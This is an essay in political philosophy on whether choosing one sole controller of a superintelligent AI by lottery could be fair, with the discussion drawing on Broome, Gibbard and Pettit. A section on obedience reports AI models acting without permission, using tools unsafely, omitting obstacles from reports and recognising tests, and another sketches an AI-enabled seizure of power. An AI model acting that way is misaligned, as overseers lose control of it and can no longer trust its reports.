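# Political equality and non-domination objections to choosing a sole AI controller by lot

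## The proposal to choose one person by lot to direct a superintelligent AI

The lottery for control of a superintelligent AI is a thought experiment about how to allot a power that people cannot divide. A superintelligent AI here means one far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task that matters for power. Suppose that such an AI exists, that it obeys its controller, and that only one person can control it. One way to pick that person without favouring anybody is to hold a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance. This lottery is *the draw*, and its winner becomes the *sole controller*, whose instructions the AI obeys and nobody else can overrule.

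The draw appeals because it ignores wealth, office, nationality and closeness to the laboratory that built the system. The objections come from two traditions in political philosophy. Republican theories of freedom (named after an old ideal of citizenship, not the American party) hold that people are unfree when someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. Theories of democratic and social equality hold that people should be equals in making the decisions that bind them and in their dealings with one another. Both traditions object to what follows the draw, when everyone but the winner lives under a power they cannot check, perhaps for ever.

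### Why control might be indivisible

Most of the writing on this point concerns states and companies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the belief that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They reason that the system would have to improve military capability very rapidly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects, and that it would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. They assume these conditions without arguing for them, because they aim to show that a race to superintelligence defeats itself on the racers' own assumptions. They also conclude that a system that let a state overpower its rivals would give the people directing it unprecedented power at home, which bears directly on the draw.

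An essay on an online forum, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, describes a domestic scenario in which DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, and the AI defeats the army. Congress orders the agency to hand over the system, and the agency refuses. Democracy then survives only if whoever controls the AI allows it. One commenter objected that an agency like DARPA would hand control to the government voluntarily, or that officials would step in well before it had such an advantage. Another doubted that the world is clearly heading for a single dominant system.

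According to *AGI and World Government*, by the research group Forethought, how far one project could pull ahead depends on how fast AI capabilities improve, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how little the leading project needs from outsiders during that time. Forethought does not claim to know these quantities, but says nobody can yet rule out a very fast, long and concentrated burst of progress. The leading project could still publish its models or give them to political leaders, but it would decide whether to do so.

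These arguments support the claim that one system might overpower everything else, but they do not show that one person must command it. A committee could command it jointly, with the AI acting only on instructions that a majority had approved, and nothing in the sources above shows that this is impossible. A defender of indivisibility could say that joint command is unstable, because any member who gained sole access even briefly could shut the others out for good. This is a reasonable worry but far from a proof. The thought experiment therefore makes a strong assumption in stipulating that control is indivisible.

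A lottery for the whole prize makes sense only if the prize cannot be divided or if dividing it would ruin it, which is supposed to be true of command over the AI. If the prize were only wealth, it could be shared equally instead. Suppose there are a hundred people and a hundred units of some resource, and each further unit does its owner less good than the one before. Before the draw, everyone would be better off with one unit than with a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting them all. The winner of command could share out the wealth afterwards, but the others would keep their shares only as long as the winner allowed.

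### Obedience is an assumption

The thought experiment also assumes an AI that reliably does what its controller wants. No developer has shown how to build one. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to the user. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done.

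OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By then, the company had cut off its most capable systems' access to the internet and resumed training them after a pause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI is still investigating the causes of the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

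These failures cast doubt on whether a controller could know that a superintelligent AI was obeying. A person who gives orders and receives incomplete reports has less control than they think, and good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. However, the failures occurred in systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and they do not prove that an obedient superintelligence is impossible.

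Developers also do not currently aim to build AI that obeys one individual unconditionally. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the latest version with the previous one and finds that the chain is essentially unchanged, that the highest-ranked instructions can come only from the Spec itself, and that the "red line" principles are the same. Users can override some rules but not the highest-ranked ones. Someone would have to deliberately build the sole controller's AI differently.

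The objections from freedom and equality concern one person's power over other people, so they are clearest when the AI obeys the winner of the draw perfectly. If the AI did not obey, the winner would not control it, and everyone, including the winner, would be subject to its power, which is a serious but different danger.

### Three uses of chance

"Rule by lottery" can mean quite different procedures. A hypothetical village of a hundred people can afford either a well or a school. Sixty want the well and forty want the school.

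The villagers could toss a coin between the two projects. This picks the *decision* by chance, and each project has a probability of one half regardless of how many villagers support it.

They could instead use *lottery voting*, in which everyone votes, and then they draw one ballot at random and carry out the choice marked on it. The well has a 60% chance and the school 40%, so each vote adds one percentage point to the chance of the project it supports. Economists call this rule "random dictatorship", which is confusing here because the voter whose ballot is drawn settles one question and has no authority over anyone afterward.

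Or they could draw one *villager* to decide about the well and everything else from then on. Only this last procedure resembles the draw for a sole controller.

On the first decision, drawing a person gives the same odds as drawing a ballot, so the chance that the drawn villager wants the well is also 60%. The procedures differ over a series of decisions. Suppose the village faces a hundred. With a fresh ballot draw each time, a given villager can expect to settle one on average, and has about a 37% chance of settling none (0.99 to the power of 100). With a single draw of a person, each villager has a 1% chance of settling all hundred, so the average is still one, but the chance of settling none is 99%. In general, with *n* people and *T* decisions, both procedures give each person an expected *T/n* decisions, but only the ballot draws spread the decisions among different people.

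So even if lottery voting treats people as equals, further argument is needed to show that drawing one person to direct the AI does too. The figures also leave out a difference that may matter more than the spread. Under lottery voting, nobody is in charge between ballot draws, whereas a person chosen by lot to direct the AI remains in charge even on days when they decide nothing.

*Sortition*, the filling of public offices by lot, also picks people rather than ballots, and it has modern advocates in AI policy. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, wants citizens chosen by lot to deliberate together about how to govern AI. A Fortune article (2023) making a similar case cites the Irish citizens' assemblies on marriage equality and abortion, which led to successful referendums. The members of those assemblies were chosen by lot but had to persuade one another, and the wider electorate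 then voted. Under the proposal to choose a sole AI controller, the lot would select one person, who would not need to persuade anybody.

### Before and after the draw

Philosophers and economists distinguish between judging a lottery *ex ante* (before the draw, when people know only the chances) and *ex post* (after the draw, when they know the result).

Suppose Ana and Ben both need a medicine, but there is only one dose, and half a dose would help neither. They toss a fair coin for it, and Ana wins. They were equal ex ante, because each had a one-half chance of getting the dose, but they are unequal ex post, because only Ana has it. Someone who cares about equality has to say which kind of equality matters, or how much each does. Many people, perhaps including Ben, would still consider the toss fair.

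If the coin instead decides which of the two will command a superintelligence, the probabilities are the same as before, but losing puts Ben in a different position after the toss. In the medicine case, he goes without something Ana has, but she gains no authority over him. Here, Ana can decide where he lives, whom he meets and what he may say, and he can do nothing to stop her. Even if she is kind and never uses that power, and Ben ends up richer and healthier than he would otherwise have been, he still depends on her staying kind.

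### The objection, premise by premise

The objection to the draw runs as follows.

1. The draw gives every entrant an equal chance of becoming the sole controller.
2. After the draw, one person holds unchecked power over all the others.
3. Being under such power is a wrong, or at least a serious loss, however the holder uses it.
4. Equal chances beforehand do not remove that loss.
5. So a fair draw does not make the arrangement acceptable.

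No philosopher or AI researcher appears to have published a sustained defence or critique of choosing a superintelligent AI's sole controller by lot. The idea of a random dictator occasionally comes up in online forum comments, usually as an aside in an argument about something else. The objection therefore has to draw on related work. Premise 2 comes from writing about AI and the concentration of power, which covers what control of a superintelligence would give its holder but hardly ever how to select the holder fairly. Premise 3 comes from republican political theory, and theories of social equality can also support it. Premise 4 draws on the philosophy of fair lotteries and on democratic theory, where the usual examples are scarce medicines, elections and public offices. None of this work was written with reference to a permanent and all-powerful office, so applying it here carries some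 risk.

The first premise is true by definition for everyone who enters the draw. A critic can still ask who gets to enter, since people born a century later will live under the result without having had a chance to win.

Anyone who expects several rival superintelligences will deny premise 2, and so will anyone who thinks the designers could bind the winner. *By Strong Default* sketches one way to bind the winner, which is to build an AI that refuses any order violating people's civil liberties. The AI would also have to resist later attempts to change this restriction, so a mistake in its design would be permanent. And if the AI refuses some of the winner's orders, the winner is no longer a sole controller in the full sense.

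People who take freedom to be the absence of actual interference will deny premise 3, which republicans accept. On their view, a controller who leaves people alone takes no freedom from them, and what matters is how likely the controller is to keep doing so. People who judge a political order by its results will also deny the premise. They will ask what an ordinary person would do with an obedient superintelligence, a question that online forums have debated at some length. Their answer could be quite hopeful, but that would not refute premise 3, which concerns the power itself.

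Defenders of the draw will probably rely mainly on denying premise 4. They can argue that if the good can't be divided, an equal chance of getting it is the only equality available, and a loser who had that chance has no complaint against the winner. A related reply is that anyone who freely entered the draw consented to the risk of losing.

Someone could also accept the first four premises and still support the draw. The conclusion is only that fairness in the selection does not make the arrangement acceptable. It might be acceptable for another reason, for instance if every alternative were worse. To show that nobody should ever hold the draw, a critic would need to add a premise about the alternatives.

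Premises 2 and 3 would apply equally to a sole controller who had won an election, inherited the position, or happened to be running the laboratory at the right time, because neither premise refers to a lottery. If the objection rests mainly on these premises, it is fundamentally an objection to having a sole controller, however that person is chosen.

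## What equal chances give each person

Defenders of the draw have to explain why an equal chance is worth something to the people who lose. The most persuasive cases come from medicine. In *Taming Chance*, Elster mentions hospital administrators who might decide to allocate kidneys by lottery. If Ana and Ben need the same kidney equally badly, many people think the hospital should toss a coin rather than give it to Ana, even though only one of them gets it either way.

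### What the coin toss adds

Standard expected-value reasoning can't easily explain this preference. Suppose saving Ana is as good as saving Ben, and call the value of each outcome 1. The coin toss then has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving Ana the kidney outright. A 90-to-10 lottery also has an expected value of 1.

The economist John Harsanyi had used this kind of reasoning in an argument for utilitarianism, and Diamond (1967) objected to it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. According to Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, the objection is that people prefer the toss because it is fair, and a theory that values all these lotteries equally leaves fairness out.

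A utilitarian could reply that the toss is better because Ben would feel worse if the administrators had just picked Ana. But this makes the value of the toss depend on Ben finding out how the hospital chose, and the toss seems fairer even if he never does.

If Diamond is right, a defender of the draw can say that the method of appointment matters in itself. Choosing someone by lot treats everyone else better than handing that person the position, even if the same person ends up in command either way.

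### Equal claims

The philosopher John Broome bases his theory of why lotteries are fair on claims. A person has a *claim* to a good when others owe it to that person, perhaps because of a need, a right or a debt of gratitude. For Broome, fairness depends on how well people's claims are satisfied relative to one another. Claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be treated equally.

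It follows that if Ana and Ben have equal claims, the perfectly fair option is to give the kidney to neither of them. Broome accepts this because he does not think fairness is all that matters. Claims also ought to be satisfied, and wasting a kidney is terrible, so the hospital should act somewhat unfairly and save someone. A lottery is less unfair than simply giving the kidney to Ana because it gives her and Ben equal chances, even though only one of them gets the kidney.

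Other writers defend lotteries as a way to divide an indivisible good into equal shares of probability. Piller objects that the good is not really divided, since one claimant still ends up with all of it. He also argues that several commentators have wrongly attributed this view to Broome, who holds only that giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally. The difference between a chance and a share matters for the draw, because the losers would have no share of power afterward, even though each had a one-in-eight-billion chance of command.

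On Broome's theory, the draw is therefore fairer than appointing the head of the laboratory that built the AI. But the theory supports holding the draw only if the benefits are large enough to justify the unfairness of the result, and sometimes they aren't. In one of Piller's examples, children who can't agree on a family outing would rather stay at home than see a sibling win the choice by lot. In another, two rival states would each prefer that neither got a prestigious project. Similarly, people might well prefer that nobody have command over everyone.

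The theory also applies only if people have claims to the good. Stone, in *Equality, Democracy, and the Right to Vote*, compares voting with sortition on the principle that random selection is appropriate when people have equal claims to a public good and there isn't enough of it to go round. A defender could apply this principle to command and say that nobody has a better claim than anyone else. That is plausible, but it would also be true if nobody had any claim to command. Broome's principle would then give no reason to hold a lottery, because there would be no claims to treat equally.

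Broome suggests weighting a lottery when claims differ in strength. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. He thinks it would be wrong to risk giving it to the second person, even at odds of 999 to 1. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery when claims are so unequal. Some people would make much worse controllers than others, but that doesn't obviously change what anyone owes them, because the danger that they would be cruel falls mainly on other people. That danger is still a strong reason not to appoint them, so a lottery with equal chances could be reckless even if it is fair to the candidates.

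### One chance in eight billion

If about eight billion people enter, each has a 0.0000000125% chance of winning. That is slightly better than the chance of tossing 33 heads in a row. A country of 80 million people would have a 1% chance of producing the winner.

On Broome's theory, the chances matter because they are equal, however small they are. But they are no real compensation for losing. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that losers should get a reason to accept the result, and that equal chances beforehand are not enough unless the result could also easily have gone the other way.

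After a coin toss, Ben can be told that he could easily have won. In the draw, this is false for every loser if "easily" means that they had a decent probability of winning. But it could be true for all of them if it means that a slight change in how the balls fell would have produced a different winner. On this second reading, the organisers would need a physically random draw. They could not use a number fixed years earlier, even if nobody knew it and the chances looked equal to everybody.

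### Keeping bad reasons out

The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries without assuming that anyone has a claim to command. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, he argues that every case for or against a lottery depends on its "sanitizing effect", meaning that a lottery makes the decision without using reasons, good or bad. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *The Luck of the Draw*, Stone's test for using a lottery is whether the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

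The best practical argument for the draw is probably that it would keep out the many bad reasons for which selectors might choose a controller. Candidates could offer selectors bribes, threaten them, or appeal to their nationality or religion, and the size of the prize would make all of this worth attempting on an enormous scale. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone note in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* that under sortition, people who want office for corrupt purposes can't obtain it more reliably than anyone else. A secure draw would leave them no selector to corrupt, though they could still try to rig the machine or the list of entrants.

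A serious drawback of choosing the AI controller by lot is that it excludes good reasons for choosing someone as well as bad ones. A hospital can first check which patients are a medical match for a kidney and how urgently they need it, then toss a coin between those who are left. The draw for AI controller includes no such checks. Its organisers could screen out violent or incompetent candidates, but someone would have to decide who failed, and bad reasons could influence that decision.

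A large randomly chosen assembly is likely to include sensible people alongside any dangerous ones. If only one person is chosen, nobody can balance a bad pick. Delannoi and colleagues report no historical examples of single officeholders chosen by lot, apart from largely ceremonial posts, such as the president of Athens for a day, and mixed systems, such as the one that combined lots and votes to choose the Doge of Venice.

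The lottery's sanitizing effect also ends with the draw. It keeps prejudice out of the choice of controller, but once in command, the winner can favour their relatives, their country or whoever flatters them.

### What Gibbard's theorem covers

Economists have a well-known result about "random dictatorship", which could look like support for the draw but actually concerns lottery voting.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers a community that must choose exactly one option from a fixed, finite list. Each voter ranks all the options, with no ties allowed. A voting method then turns these rankings into a probability for each option. The result applies to methods that meet three conditions:

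- There are at least three options.
- The method is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no voter can ever raise their own expected utility by submitting a false ranking.
- If every voter ranks one option below some other option, the lower one has no chance of winning. Economists call this *ex post* Pareto optimality.

Gibbard proves that any such method amounts to picking a voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and choosing that voter's favourite option. He credits this corollary of his main theorem to Hugo Sonnenschein. The probabilities need not be equal, but if the method must also treat all *n* voters alike, each voter has a 1/*n* chance of being picked.

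It is easy to see why nobody gains by lying. Write *x<sub>j</sub>* for the option at the top of voter *j*'s ballot, and *u<sub>i</sub>* for how much voter *i* values each option. With equal chances, voter *i*'s expected utility is

(1/*n*) × *u<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) + (1/*n*) × the sum of *u<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) over all the other voters.

Voter *i* controls only the first term, and maximises it by ranking their true favourite first. If someone else's ballot is drawn, voter *i*'s ballot makes no difference. Under ordinary plurality voting, by contrast, people who support a third candidate with no real chance of winning can often do better by voting for their second choice.

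Gibbard calls methods of this kind "grossly defective" ways of making community decisions, and takes his theorem to show how much a community must give up to rule out strategic voting. One defect is that the method can miss a compromise that everybody wants. Suppose Ana values three options at 1, 0.7 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.7 and 1. Drawing a ballot gives each of them an expected value of 0.5. Both would rather have the second option for certain, which they value at 0.7, but it can't win because neither ranks it first.

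The ban on ties also matters. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that if voters can be indifferent between options, no extension of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness.

The theorem also covers only a single choice from a known list. A sole controller would keep deciding questions that nobody had listed, and could change their mind at any time.

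A defender might try to apply the theorem to the appointment itself by treating the candidates as the options. Everyone would rank the candidates, and the top name on one ballot picked at random would take command. This method would match the draw only if all the voters put themselves first. If a million people put the same trusted doctor first, she would have a million times the chance of someone with a single vote. The draw also breaks Gibbard's third condition because it ignores these rankings. It would give a chance even to a man whom everyone, including himself, ranked below the doctor.

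### Two out of three would exclude the third

The defender also cannot rely on people voting for equal chances. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must vote on a lottery for sole control, and each cares only about their own chance of winning. Equal chances give each one third. Ana proposes 50% for herself, 50% for Ben and nothing for Carla. Ana and Ben prefer this, so it beats equal chances by two votes to one.

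Carla can then offer Ben 60% and keep 40% for herself. That proposal wins too, since Ben gains ten points and Carla gains forty. Ana can reply by offering Carla an even split that excludes Ben. This can go on for ever, because any two people can take the third person's chance and share it. If the third person has no chance to take, one of the other two has at least half, and the third person can join the other to take that share and divide it.

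With eight billion people, a bare majority could roughly double its members' chances by excluding everyone else. If people care only about winning, then, majority preference does not support the equal draw. Real people would also care about who might rule them, and some might prefer equal chances for that reason. Carla's complaint about the 50/50/0 lottery must be that it is unfair to her, whatever the other two want. The case for equal chances therefore needs something like Broome's account of claims or Stone's ban on bad reasons.

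### A kidney and command over others

Unlike a lottery for a kidney, a lottery for command gives the winner power over the losers as part of the prize. Losing command isn't always the graver loss, though. If Ana wins the kidney, Ben may die, which could well be worse than living under a kind ruler.

Some real lotteries come closer to this. Elster mentions a divorcing couple who agree to toss a coin for custody of their children. The winner gains authority over the children, but not over the parent who lost the toss. Delannoi and colleagues mention lotteries among people stranded in a lifeboat to decide which of them the others will eat. The loser is part of what the others get, but only one person bears the burden so that the rest can survive, whereas the draw for command subjects everyone except the winner.

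Broome's theory may not be able to account for this difference. Whether people have equal claims to the kidney or to command, the draw gives the winner everything they claimed and the losers nothing. Comparing how fully each person's claim is satisfied therefore doesn't show that the winner of command also rules the losers.

The difference does appear when Broome weighs fairness against other considerations. Giving Ana the kidney leaves Ben no worse off than if the hospital had thrown it away, so there is a strong reason to use it. Giving Ana command may leave Ben worse off than if nobody had it, which is a reason not to hold the draw. But on this approach subjection is only one harm among others, and the benefits could outweigh it if Ana made everyone rich and healthy.

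A critic of the draw can go further and argue that each person has a claim *not* to live under someone else's unchecked power. On this view, leaving the position empty fully satisfies everyone's claim. Withholding the kidney is fair only because Ana and Ben both go without something they need, but withholding command would be fair and also give everyone what they are owed. The draw would satisfy the claim only for the winner. It would still be fairer than giving command directly to Ana, because the losers would have had equal chances, but it would be less fair than leaving the position empty and would satisfy fewer claims.

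Broome's theory can therefore accommodate the objection if people have such a claim, but it leaves open where claims come from. A defender of the draw could deny that the claim exists. Or they could argue that the position can't be left empty, because someone will take command anyway, and that a lottery is at least fairer than letting the quickest or strongest person have it.

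## Domination, or living under a power one cannot check

Republican theorists think that people have a claim, based on freedom, against living under anyone's unchecked power. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is the best-known modern defender of this view and developed it in books such as *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012). In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces the idea to ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. Slaves were unfree because they depended on a master's will, even if the master let them do nearly anything they liked.

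If Pettit is right, everyone who loses the draw also loses their freedom, whatever the winner does next.

### From interference to domination

Pettit starts with *interference*. Suppose Ben can praise the government, criticise it or keep quiet. Someone interferes in this choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misleading Ben about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. A fine for criticism replaces an option, because criticising the government and paying a fine is different from criticising it without being fined. Manipulation also counts, so a controller who had the AI manipulate people into silence would be interfering with them just as much as one who had it cut off their phones.

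Some interference leaves people free. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, retells an example of Pettit's, roughly as follows. Ben gives Ana the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Later he wants it immediately, and she refuses. She is interfering with him, but on his instructions, so he is still in control. In his 1997 book, Pettit wrote that interference is less arbitrary the more it is "forced to track" the affected person's interests and ideas. The tracking must be forced, so it isn't enough for Ana to do what Ben wants just because she feels like it.

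Ana dominates Ben in a choice if she has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if she never does. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The employer still dominates the worker, who can speak freely only with the employer's permission.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit contrasts this with the view of Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher who defended freedom as non-interference. Berlin compared options to doors and held that a person chooses freely only if all the doors are open, including the ones they don't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them. Even a doorkeeper who lets everybody through has what Pettit calls standby control.

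Many dominated choices are too trivial to matter much. Ana may be able to exclude Ben from her weekly card game whenever she likes, but she dominates him as a *person* only if her power extends to his basic liberties. Pettit's examples include speech, religion, association, movement, owning property and changing jobs. A basic liberty must be a choice that everyone can make at the same time, so driving on whichever side of the road one prefers does not count. Each society works out the details through its laws and customs, which were different in Rome.

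No law can protect these liberties perfectly, so Pettit proposes the *eyeball test* as a standard for how much protection is enough. People have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of anyone's power to interfere with them. The test allows for some crime and for some inequality in luxuries such as yachts. It depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid, whatever they actually feel. A timid man can pass the test even if he fears a neighbour who has no power over him, and a woman who bravely defies a tyrant still fails it if he could have her arrested.

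The losers of the draw would fail this test. The winner could interfere with any of their basic liberties, and no court, employer or angry crowd could punish the winner for it. Some losers might still be brave enough to look the winner in the eye, but they would have good reason not to.

According to Pettit, domination also comes in degrees, depending on how lasting the power is, what kinds of interference it allows, and how difficult or dangerous it would be for its holder to use. A mugger's power lasts a few minutes, and using it could send him to prison. A sole controller's power might last for ever, cover every kind of interference and carry no risk. But Pettit also thinks a person's ability to interfere varies with how congenial they find interfering. A gentle winner would therefore dominate people somewhat less than a cruel one. This helps defenders of the draw, but probably only a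 little, because gentle people can change.

### The kindly master

Roman writers made the point about goodwill by imagining a slave with a kind master. Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* offers a more modern example. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos, 2021) discusses the play in an imaginary lunch conversation between Pettit and a student, taking Pettit's views from his books. Nora's husband, Torvald, is a banker, and nineteenth-century law gives him enormous power over her. He adores her and denies her almost nothing, and although he forbids her to eat macaroons, she hides them in her skirts.

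Nora can do as she likes only while Torvald is happy to let her. If he turned against her, nothing would protect her. The Pettit of the dialogue concludes that she is lucky to have such a husband but is not free.

Suppose Ana wins the draw and is as kind as Torvald. She has the AI cure diseases and give everyone a generous income, and she tells it to leave people's speech, worship and travel alone. Ben publishes a pamphlet calling her a usurper, and nothing happens to him. If freedom is non-interference, Ben may be freer than anyone in history. For a republican, he is in Nora's position, because he could publish the pamphlet only with Ana's permission. In one respect he is worse off than Nora, because she leaves Torvald at the end of the play and Ben has nowhere to go that is outside Ana's power.

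Ana's generosity still matters to Ben's freedom. Pettit accepts that someone who is too ill or poor to do a thing cannot be free to do it. By curing Ben's illness, Ana gives him options he never had before, but she also controls whether he keeps them.

None of this means that Ana has done anything wrong. Pettit allows that a master may wish he didn't have his power. He also argues in his 2026 draft that people can complain of domination without accusing anyone of causing it, and can address the complaint to whoever can put it right. So Ben's complaint may be against the organisers of the draw, or the governments that could have stopped it. A sincere promise from Ana never to interfere wouldn't answer his complaint, because she could break the promise without penalty.

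The student in the dialogue replies that whether Nora is unfree depends on which conception of freedom one adopts. The example may also seem more persuasive than it should because Torvald is patronising, and because readers know what many real husbands did with the same legal powers. These features make Nora's situation bad even if depending on a reliably kind person is harmless.

### Rules and popular control

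Republicans disagree about what would stop Ana's power from being domination. Frank Lovett, another leading republican theorist, has defended a fairly modest condition, under which power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, limit how its holder can use it. The people living under the rules need not have a say in them.

Pettit wants more than this. According to Moen, he now prefers the word "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", partly because people often call an action arbitrary when it breaks established rules. Pettit worries that the rules themselves may go against the interests of the people living under them.

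Imagine that the AI holds Ana to strict procedures. She must publish every law a year in advance, apply it to everybody, including herself, and never single anyone out. She then passes a law that nobody may live more than ten kilometres from where they were born. Someone who follows Lovett could say that these procedures have removed much of the arbitrariness from her power, since everyone knows what the law requires and she can't make exceptions for her friends. For Pettit, she still dominates everyone, because she alone decides which laws to pass. Pettit makes the same point about states, distinguishing their discretion over the law from their power to trap or single out individuals.

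His remedy for states is popular control. Citizens choose who governs and can challenge the government in the courts, in the media and on the streets. They must share this control equally enough that someone who dislikes a new law can reasonably put it down to bad luck. Critics such as Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, reply that a people powerful enough to control the state could also dominate any individual.

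The disagreement between Lovett and Pettit matters little for a sole controller in the full sense, because neither of their conditions is met. A rule is effective only if the person it constrains can't set it aside, and a sole controller can set aside any rule because nobody can overrule them. If Ana follows rules because she thinks they are good, she can stop if she changes her mind.

If the AI refused to obey the lottery winner beyond certain limits, Lovett and Pettit would disagree about whether those limits could be enough to prevent domination. On Lovett's view, they might be if they were well designed. On Pettit's view, the people living under the winner would also need to share control over what the winner did within those limits.

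### Two kinds of possibility

A defender of the draw might object that everyone already risks falling under someone else's power, so it may seem arbitrary to complain about the draw in particular.

Pettit answers a similar worry by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *that* someone will gain power over Ben, or it may be possible *for* someone who already has such power to interfere with him. Someone dominates Ben only in the second case.

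In a republic with a small monarchist party, how much citizens should worry about one day having an absolute king depends on how likely that is. Once they have a king, they have reason to worry about what he is likely to do, but they can also object to living under his power. In Pettit's view, this second complaint remains however unlikely the king is to harm them.

Pettit does not discuss lotteries for power, but his distinction can be applied to the draw. Beforehand, it is possible that Ana will gain power over Ben, and equally possible that he will gain power over her, but it is not yet possible for either to interfere with the other. If Ana wins, it becomes possible for her to interfere with Ben whenever she likes, and he has no similar power over her. Their chances were equal only while neither dominated the other, which gives republicans a reason to accept premise 4, that equal chances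 beforehand do not remove the loss.

This description assumes that nobody controls the AI before the draw, but in practice somebody probably would. If the laboratory that built it could cancel the lottery and keep the AI, the people running the laboratory already dominate everyone else, and the draw transfers their power to the winner.

When domination starts also depends on what the winner knows. Pettit argues that people who don't know they are able to interfere don't really have the power to do so. If the organisers put Ana's name in a sealed envelope, she dominates nobody until she finds out that she has won. Ben's knowledge makes no difference. On Pettit's account, someone can live under another person's power for years and learn of it only afterwards, so hiding the result from the public would not prevent domination.

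Pettit thinks people should worry about future domination in proportion to its probability. With eight billion entrants, Ben will almost certainly lose the draw and live under the winner's domination, so on Pettit's view he has strong reason to worry even before it takes place.

### How many people the winner dominates

It is easy to work out how many people will lose their freedom in this way. Suppose *N* people enter, and person *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of winning. Person *i* then has a probability of 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>* of ending up under the winner's power. Adding this up over all the entrants gives

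(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) + … + (1 − *p<sub>N</sub>*) = *N* − 1,

because the chances of winning must add up to 1. This isn't just an average. There is always exactly one winner, who always dominates exactly *N* − 1 of the entrants.

The winner dominates the same number of people whether everyone has an equal chance, one person has a 90% chance, or the head of the laboratory is certain to win. Changing the odds only changes who is likely to dominate the others.

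The same arithmetic applies to *N* patients who need one kidney. But throwing away the kidney raises the number who go without from *N* − 1 to *N*, whereas giving no one command of the AI reduces the number of people under a sole controller from *N* − 1 to zero.

The domination objection is therefore an argument against having a sole controller, not against lotteries as such. If someone will inevitably take control, it gives no reason to prefer one method of selection to another.

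It also leaves out the people who didn't enter, such as young children and everyone born after the draw, whom the winner would dominate too. And it leaves out the domination that already exists. Many people live under employers, husbands or dictators who can interfere with them more or less at will, and Ana could stop all of this. A woman with a violent husband and a corrupt local police chief might exchange two cruel masters for one who was distant and kind, and she could reasonably be glad of it.

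A republican can accept that the wife's life has improved, and even that she suffers less domination than before. But her protection from her husband now depends on Ana's goodwill, when it could have depended on laws that she and her fellow citizens controlled.

Ana's own freedom is also debatable. Nobody dominates her, but in the republican tradition a free person is someone who enjoys liberty equally with others. Pettit quotes Cicero: "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". If Cicero is right, the draw leaves *N* − 1 people under domination and nobody with the full status of a free person.

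### If the winner is 99% likely to be benign

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think republicans are wrong to treat unused power as a loss of freedom in itself. In their view, Ben is free to do something as long as nobody prevents him from doing it. His *overall* freedom, as Moen explains their view, comes in degrees and depends on which combinations of actions are open to him and how likely other people are to stop him. Someone with great power over Ben may therefore reduce his overall freedom, but only to the extent that they are likely to use that power.

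A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could favour the draw. Suppose there are 100 combinations of actions that Ben could perform if nobody interfered with him. A benign winner would leave all 100 open, and a malign one would leave only 10. If the winner is 99% likely to be benign, Ben can expect to have

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 = 99.1 combinations.

Now suppose he would have 95 in a well-run democracy, because ordinary laws and crime would close off the rest. On this measure, he can expect to be freer under the sole controller. Pettit quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley, who made a similar claim that an absolute government could be as free as the purest democracy.

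Pettit thinks the 99% is irrelevant to whether the winner dominates Ben. He also thinks measuring freedom by probability has an absurd implication, which he calls "liberation by ingratiation". On that measure, Ben could make himself freer by flattering Ana so that she becomes less likely to interfere with him. Berlin had made a similar objection to the idea that people are free whenever they can do what they want. If that were true, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison.

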